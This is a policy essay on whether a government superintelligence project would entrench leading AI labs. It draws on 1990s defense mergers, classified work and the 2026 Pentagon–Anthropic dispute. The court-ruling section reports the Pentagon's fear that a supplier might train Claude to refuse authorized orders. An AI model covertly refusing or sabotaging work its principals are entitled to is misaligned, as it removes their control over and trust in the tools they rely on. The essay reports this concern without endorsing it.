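Competition authorities would normally scrutinize a merger of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because it would leave customers with far fewer choices. If the three were building superintelligence for the Pentagon, they could argue that national security required the merger. That argument could succeed even if it were legally weak, as long as the Pentagon supported it and the authorities were reluctant to sue.

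The Pentagon has encouraged mergers before. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the biggest defense contractors to a dinner that the industry now calls the Last Supper. They warned that military spending was about to fall much further. Companies had been merging since 1986, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Distillation of the Defense Industry*, but Aspin and Perry urged them to merge much more and much faster.

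The number of prime contractors in aerospace and defense fell from 51 to five during the 1990s, as the Department of Defense reported in 2022. Dubach says this took four years, but the department gives only the decade. Its counts for particular weapons show that much of the decline had happened by 1998:

| Type of equipment | US contractors in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
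| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Pentagon also helped pay for the mergers. In July 1993 it began letting contractors bill it for the costs of combining their operations, such as closing plants and moving staff. *Defense Industry Restructuring*, 1997 testimony by Congress's auditors at the GAO, says the Pentagon made this change partly "in response to industry requests". Brookings' *Merger Mania* blames pressure from the chief executives of Martin Marietta, Lockheed, Loral and Hughes, and a "secret reinterpretation" of the rules. This is a direct charge of capture, though it concerns the defense industry of the 1990s.

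The Pentagon replied that the mergers would save it money. It expected to pay $856 million toward seven of them and save $4.1 billion, but the auditors doubted that all of the savings were due to the mergers. GAO's *Defense Industry Restructuring* (1998) traced $489 million of the savings to better business practices at one Lockheed Martin location. Company officials admitted that they could have made some of those improvements without merging.

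The comparison with AI is weakened by the fact that the contractors merged because their market was shrinking. The Department of Defense cites a study in which defense mergers averaged $10–11 billion a year when military budgets were falling, but only $4.5 billion a year during the growth after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Spending on AI is rising, so the labs don't have that reason to merge, and the government would probably have to push them to do it.

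Defense work didn't exempt the contractors from competition law, either. Antitrust reviews in the 1990s found problems with some of the mergers and led to remedies, according to GAO's 1998 report *Defense Industry*, which found little evidence at that point of harm to military programs. More recently, Lockheed Martin dropped its planned purchase of the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne after the Federal Trade Commission sued to stop it, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. The Pentagon has also become warier of mergers since the Last Supper. In 2022 its officials promised to review them more closely, although they acknowledged that studies hadn't found a strong link between consolidation and higher prices.

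Working for the government might even make the labs more accountable. When Congress worried about the merger payments, it passed a law in 1994 requiring a senior official to certify that the savings would exceed the costs, and then sent auditors to check the figures. Congress could attach similar conditions to The Project, including the limits on lobbying and moneymaking that Hadshar and Davidson suggested. A private lab that takes no public money faces much less of this scrutiny.

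Still, the auditors published their doubts in 1998, after the mergers they had studied were complete. The Pentagon can also choose agreements with fewer checks. HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as exempt from federal cost accounting standards, the rules for how contractors calculate what they charge. The Pentagon uses such agreements to attract companies that are new to defense work and might be put off by the paperwork. That makes sense for a small startup but less sense for OpenAI, which is one of the most valuable private companies in the world.

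### Secrecy

Classified work needs cleared people in approved buildings. To get its own clearance, a company needs a sponsor, either a government agency or an already cleared contractor, and sponsors want a reason to share classified information with it. Dubach calls clearances a "moat". He puts the average wait for a personal clearance at 243 days, with up to a year for the most sensitive work, and says companies are competing for a small pool of people who already have one. In his view, the first lab to build a separate cleared organization will have an advantage that rivals can't overcome quickly.

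A 243-day delay is a nuisance in ordinary defense contracting, but it would matter much more on Aschenbrenner's timeline, where AI might go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in about a year. A rival that had to wait for clearances during that year would lose about eight months of it.

Classification also keeps information from people who aren't competitors. Journalists might never hear that a model had failed a safety test, and outside researchers couldn't repeat the test without permission. Civilian companies would learn less too. Dubach contrasts classified AI with the transistor, invented at AT&T's Bell Labs. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced AT&T to license its patents for free, and young companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild used them to build a civilian industry. He argues that nothing similar will open up classified AI. Aschenbrenner's more hopeful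 example was the Boeing 707, but in that case the contractor itself brought the military technology to the civilian market.

Dubach is less convincing when he suggests that military work is already making the labs more secretive. By his own account, OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and didn't disclose the design of GPT-4 in 2023, before its 2025 contract. Two months after the contract, OpenAI released its first open models in six years. Commercial rivalry explains this history better. Classification would matter mainly because it could legally require the secrecy that companies now choose, and employees who talk could face prison.

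Even so, there may be no safe alternative. Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year investigating how a government project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. Their study for their company Gladstone AI, *America's Superintelligence Project*, concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Insiders told them that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything it did.

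Some of the evidence is public. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese companies, a Chinese hacking group sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, and Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that gave access to sensitive data in the cloud. These cases show a real threat, but not that anyone regularly steals model weights. Harris and Harris rely on unnamed sources for that claim, which is understandable but makes the claim hard to check.

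Harris and Harris harshly criticize the labs' leaders. Researchers told them that executives at some top labs had shut down calls for better security. One former researcher said that labs were trying to crack down on employees they suspected of talking to the government. A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company's leaders knew about the spying but didn't care, because the government would at most punish them lightly, while stronger security might make them lose the race to AGI. Harris and Harris note that not everyone shares this view, and that most labs have improved their security somewhat since their earlier investigation ended in 2024.

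These findings support secrecy but give little reason to trust the same executives to run a secret project. If Harris and Harris are right, the leading labs neglected security because it would have slowed them down, and a government contract would now pay them to fix the problem. A former executive of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit told Harris and Harris that legislators who knew how compromised one lab might be would want to "shut this all down". They explain that he meant moving the most sensitive research out of badly protected companies, which would hurt the incumbents. Harris and Harris want oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked, and a plan for eventually sharing its benefits with ordinary Americans.

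The labs would also lose some of their staff under strict secrecy. Harris and Harris write that a large fraction of the researchers at American frontier labs are Chinese nationals, and the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens. Clearances also wouldn't address the Chinese-made components in American data centers, which Harris and Harris say will take years to replace. The government could reduce incumbents' advantage by publishing its security requirements and sponsoring clearances for any capable company that meets them.

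## 2026: government pressure and the argument over ownership

Anthropic had much of what is supposed to protect an incumbent. The Pentagon had granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and American intelligence and defense agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. In February 2026 the government tried to cut the company off completely after a disagreement over two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

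### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to block prohibited uses.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

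Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon shut a company out of sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

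Aschenbrenner had imagined companies being "DPA'd" to build superintelligence. Hegseth only wanted to use an existing product on his own terms, and he never carried out the threat, so it remains unclear whether the Defense Production Act would have allowed it.

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. The formal letter declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk arrived on March 4. It was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who wrote that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". That same morning, Michael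 wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

Late on February 27, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a deal to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, the deal included the same two conditions Anthropic had insisted on. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows use "for all lawful purposes", much the same wording Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI relied instead on technical controls. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind a safety system that OpenAI operates and updates, so it could check for violations. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater".

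However well these controls work, they gave OpenAI more technical control over its deployed models than Anthropic ever had over Claude. That makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic mainly because it feared interference.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains. On March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked one designation and the wider orders. In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined to pause the other designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

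The final rulings split the same way. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech without first giving it a chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the second designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model wouldn't do authorized work, as reported by Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, although Lin found the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic illegal.

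Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, so Morse predicted on November 20 that it would probably rehear this case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

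The Pentagon's best argument is that although Anthropic can't alter a Claude model the Pentagon has already installed, it trains each replacement and could train one to refuse certain orders. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to test new versions, which it does, or to buy from another company, which Lin agreed it may do. But it isn't a good reason to make a company that sells trucks to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department.

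### What the dispute says about capture

The dispute counts against the simplest form of the charge that government work protects incumbents. Anthropic's clearance and contract didn't protect it, because the Pentagon could turn to several other labs. But switching was slow. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and, according to Huamani, was still removing it in late September.

But OpenAI, which gained from Anthropic's fall, was also an incumbent, and it doesn't seem to have sought its rival's punishment. OpenAI (2026) said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and it told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labeled a risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Industry groups also backed Anthropic in an April brief that TechNet (2026) published. They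 had good reason to, since the government could do the same to other suppliers. This episode shows favoritism toward whichever leading company gets along with the administration, which doesn't help a small new lab either.

If the labs merged, the Pentagon could no longer switch suppliers, and the government can punish a supplier only to the extent that it can do without the supplier's product. The government's response to Anthropic's next model hinted at this limit. In April the company announced Mythos, which it was deploying to defend software against hackers. Within weeks, White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model, while the government's lawyers were still defending the blacklist.

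### Would a seized lab keep working?

The dispute got people in Silicon Valley talking about nationalization. During it, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this didn't seem very likely on the current path. Wilkins also reports, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned companies to expect nationalization if they put office workers out of a job while snubbing the military. In April, The Atlantic reported in *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* that several senators had proposed bills telling agencies to explore "potential nationalization", and that the release of Mythos had led to more talk of the Defense Production Act inside the administration.

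The most detailed argument that seizing a lab would backfire comes from jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by someone who spent a few years on the technical side of one. It imagines the government forcing a reluctant lab to remove a model's built-in refusals:

1. The lab complies, but people stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual.
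2. Three or four crucial researchers leave within a month. Many top researchers are already rich and can work anywhere, so the government has little hold over them.
3. Investors notice the political risk. The lab has promised to buy billions of dollars of computing power and now struggles to raise the money.
4. The government rescues the lab in exchange for board seats and more classified work, which slows it down further.
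5. Customers move to better models, and the government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

The real dispute has so far not matched this thought experiment well. In June, four months after the blacklisting, Anthropic filed to go public amid talk of a trillion-dollar valuation. That is only a partial test, though, because Lin had blocked the harshest measures by then and nobody had forced Anthropic to retrain anything.

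The essay also contains the best objection to its own argument. Labs are trying to automate their research, and a patient government could wait until they succeed. A lab run by 15 executives with AI systems doing most of the work would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable people. On Aschenbrenner's timeline, AI would take over the research soon after the government stepped in, so the researchers' threat to quit would lose its force just when the government most wanted control.

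jhallard thinks a government frustrated with the best labs might pick a weaker but more willing one as its champion. It could steer chips toward the champion, speed up its employees' visas and exempt it from clearance rules. Competitors would give up, and without them the champion would slow down too. Merging all the leading labs would avoid picking one champion but remove the competition even faster.

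### Public ownership instead of contracts

Several writers in 2026 argued that if the public is going to pay for the labs, it should own them outright instead of hiring them as contractors.

Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI companies built their models by taking humanity's collective work, so the public should own the result. It also argues that AI investment may be a bubble, and that if taxpayers rescue the industry they should get ownership in return, unlike in 2008. The second argument is stronger because a bailout gives the government something to bargain with. If the public's writing went into the models, that is a reason for the public to share in the profits, but a tax or a public shareholding could do that without the government running a lab.

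Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose a more specific plan. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may never make lasting profits, because a new model loses its value within months and open and Chinese competitors give similar ones away. If investors abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take them over and split them in two. Research would go to something like the national laboratories, and the data centers would become regulated public utilities. Researchers would get civil service pay, and executives and investors would get no golden parachute. Schneier and Sanders also want the labs to give up on building AGI, so the purpose of their plan is almost the opposite of The Project's.

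Schneier and Sanders's plan answers the charge of favoritism much better than Aschenbrenner's, since the incumbents' shareholders would lose their companies. But if free models are only a few months behind, it isn't obvious why the public should buy the labs. Researchers could also leave for any private lab that still paid more. After the events of February, "democratic control" also needs a more careful design than they give it. They want Congress to oversee the labs, but a president who can order every agency to drop a critical supplier would have far more power over an agency of his own.

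The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that officials would pick winners and losers if the government owned AI. That is true, but it is nearly as true of government contracts. The Pentagon cut off one lab and signed with another on the same day without owning a share of either.

### The nuclear comparison

Officials have also compared AI to the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that they draw attention to the danger of letting one person make enormous decisions alone. But she argues that a president who launches nuclear weapons causes the harm directly, while the head of an AI company releases a product to millions of people, some of whom may misuse it, and that this kind of public release has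 no nuclear equivalent.

Her account of nuclear command also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument from checks and balances, because the American president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have tried to limit this power, and polls show that most Americans are uneasy about it. Putting superintelligence under the same chain of command could replace one person's control, a chief executive's, with another's. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

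### The forecast against the record

Two scorecards compare *Situational Awareness* with what has happened since. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) found in March that the government's response was behind the forecast, though the period predicted for The Project had not yet ended. Harris supplied the prompts and the framing, but Anthropic's Claude did most of the analysis and Google's Gemini checked it, so models from two potential members of The Project graded the prediction. Dubach, whose evidence ends on May 21, similarly found that the forecasts about technology and infrastructure did well and the political ones mostly didn't.

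| Aschenbrenner's forecast | The record |
|---|---|
| The leading labs merge | They remain separate companies and compete for government work |
| Congress appropriates trillions | It had not by May, and in August Schneier and Sanders still saw frontier AI as a gap in its $200 billion research portfolio |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | The labs still run their own research, though some do classified work |
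| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | None had formed by May, and the US was selling chips to Gulf states in ordinary commercial deals |
| The government directs the work | It has fought over how it may use the models, but the companies still decide what to train |

Dubach gives Aschenbrenner partial credit because defense contracting was growing, citing Anthropic's Pentagon contract and Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centers. This is too generous, because Trump had ordered agencies to drop Anthropic three months before Dubach's cutoff, and Stargate is an investment plan, not a government project. Dubach's finding that export controls had loosened also needs an update. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that since November 19 has required licenses for advanced chips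 in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule is closer to the policy Aschenbrenner wanted, but it doesn't create a coalition.

Among other federal actions, Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 sounds most like The Project. According to Dubach, it used explicit Manhattan Project language and mobilized the Energy Department's national laboratories to speed up science with AI. But it lacked The Project's structure, since it neither merged companies nor committed trillions of dollars. It also doesn't clearly favor incumbents.

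On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). Putting an intelligence chief in charge is a small step toward The Project because it treats AI as a matter for the national security state, but it doesn't yet favor any company.

The clearest request for favorable treatment came from a company, when Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that the labs could discuss safety. A waiver could make AI safer, but it could also help the leading companies coordinate against everyone else, and it would be a small step toward merging them. For now, even talking about a slowdown carries a legal risk. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing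 AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

In October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas are ordinary regulation and burden the incumbents, so they are not a step toward The Project or toward favoritism.

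The event most like Aschenbrenner's scenario came in December. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. On December 5 the two companies announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the government first. They did not announce a pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, but they restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

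Aschenbrenner expected an alarming demonstration of this kind to draw in the security agencies, and in this case an agency reportedly tried to decide what the labs should research and who should do it. That is a step toward The Project, though it was a request and covered only one subject. It could also favor the incumbents, since a small team working with the agency would know things that other companies were not allowed to learn. Aschenbrenner expected the rest of The Project to follow by 2028.
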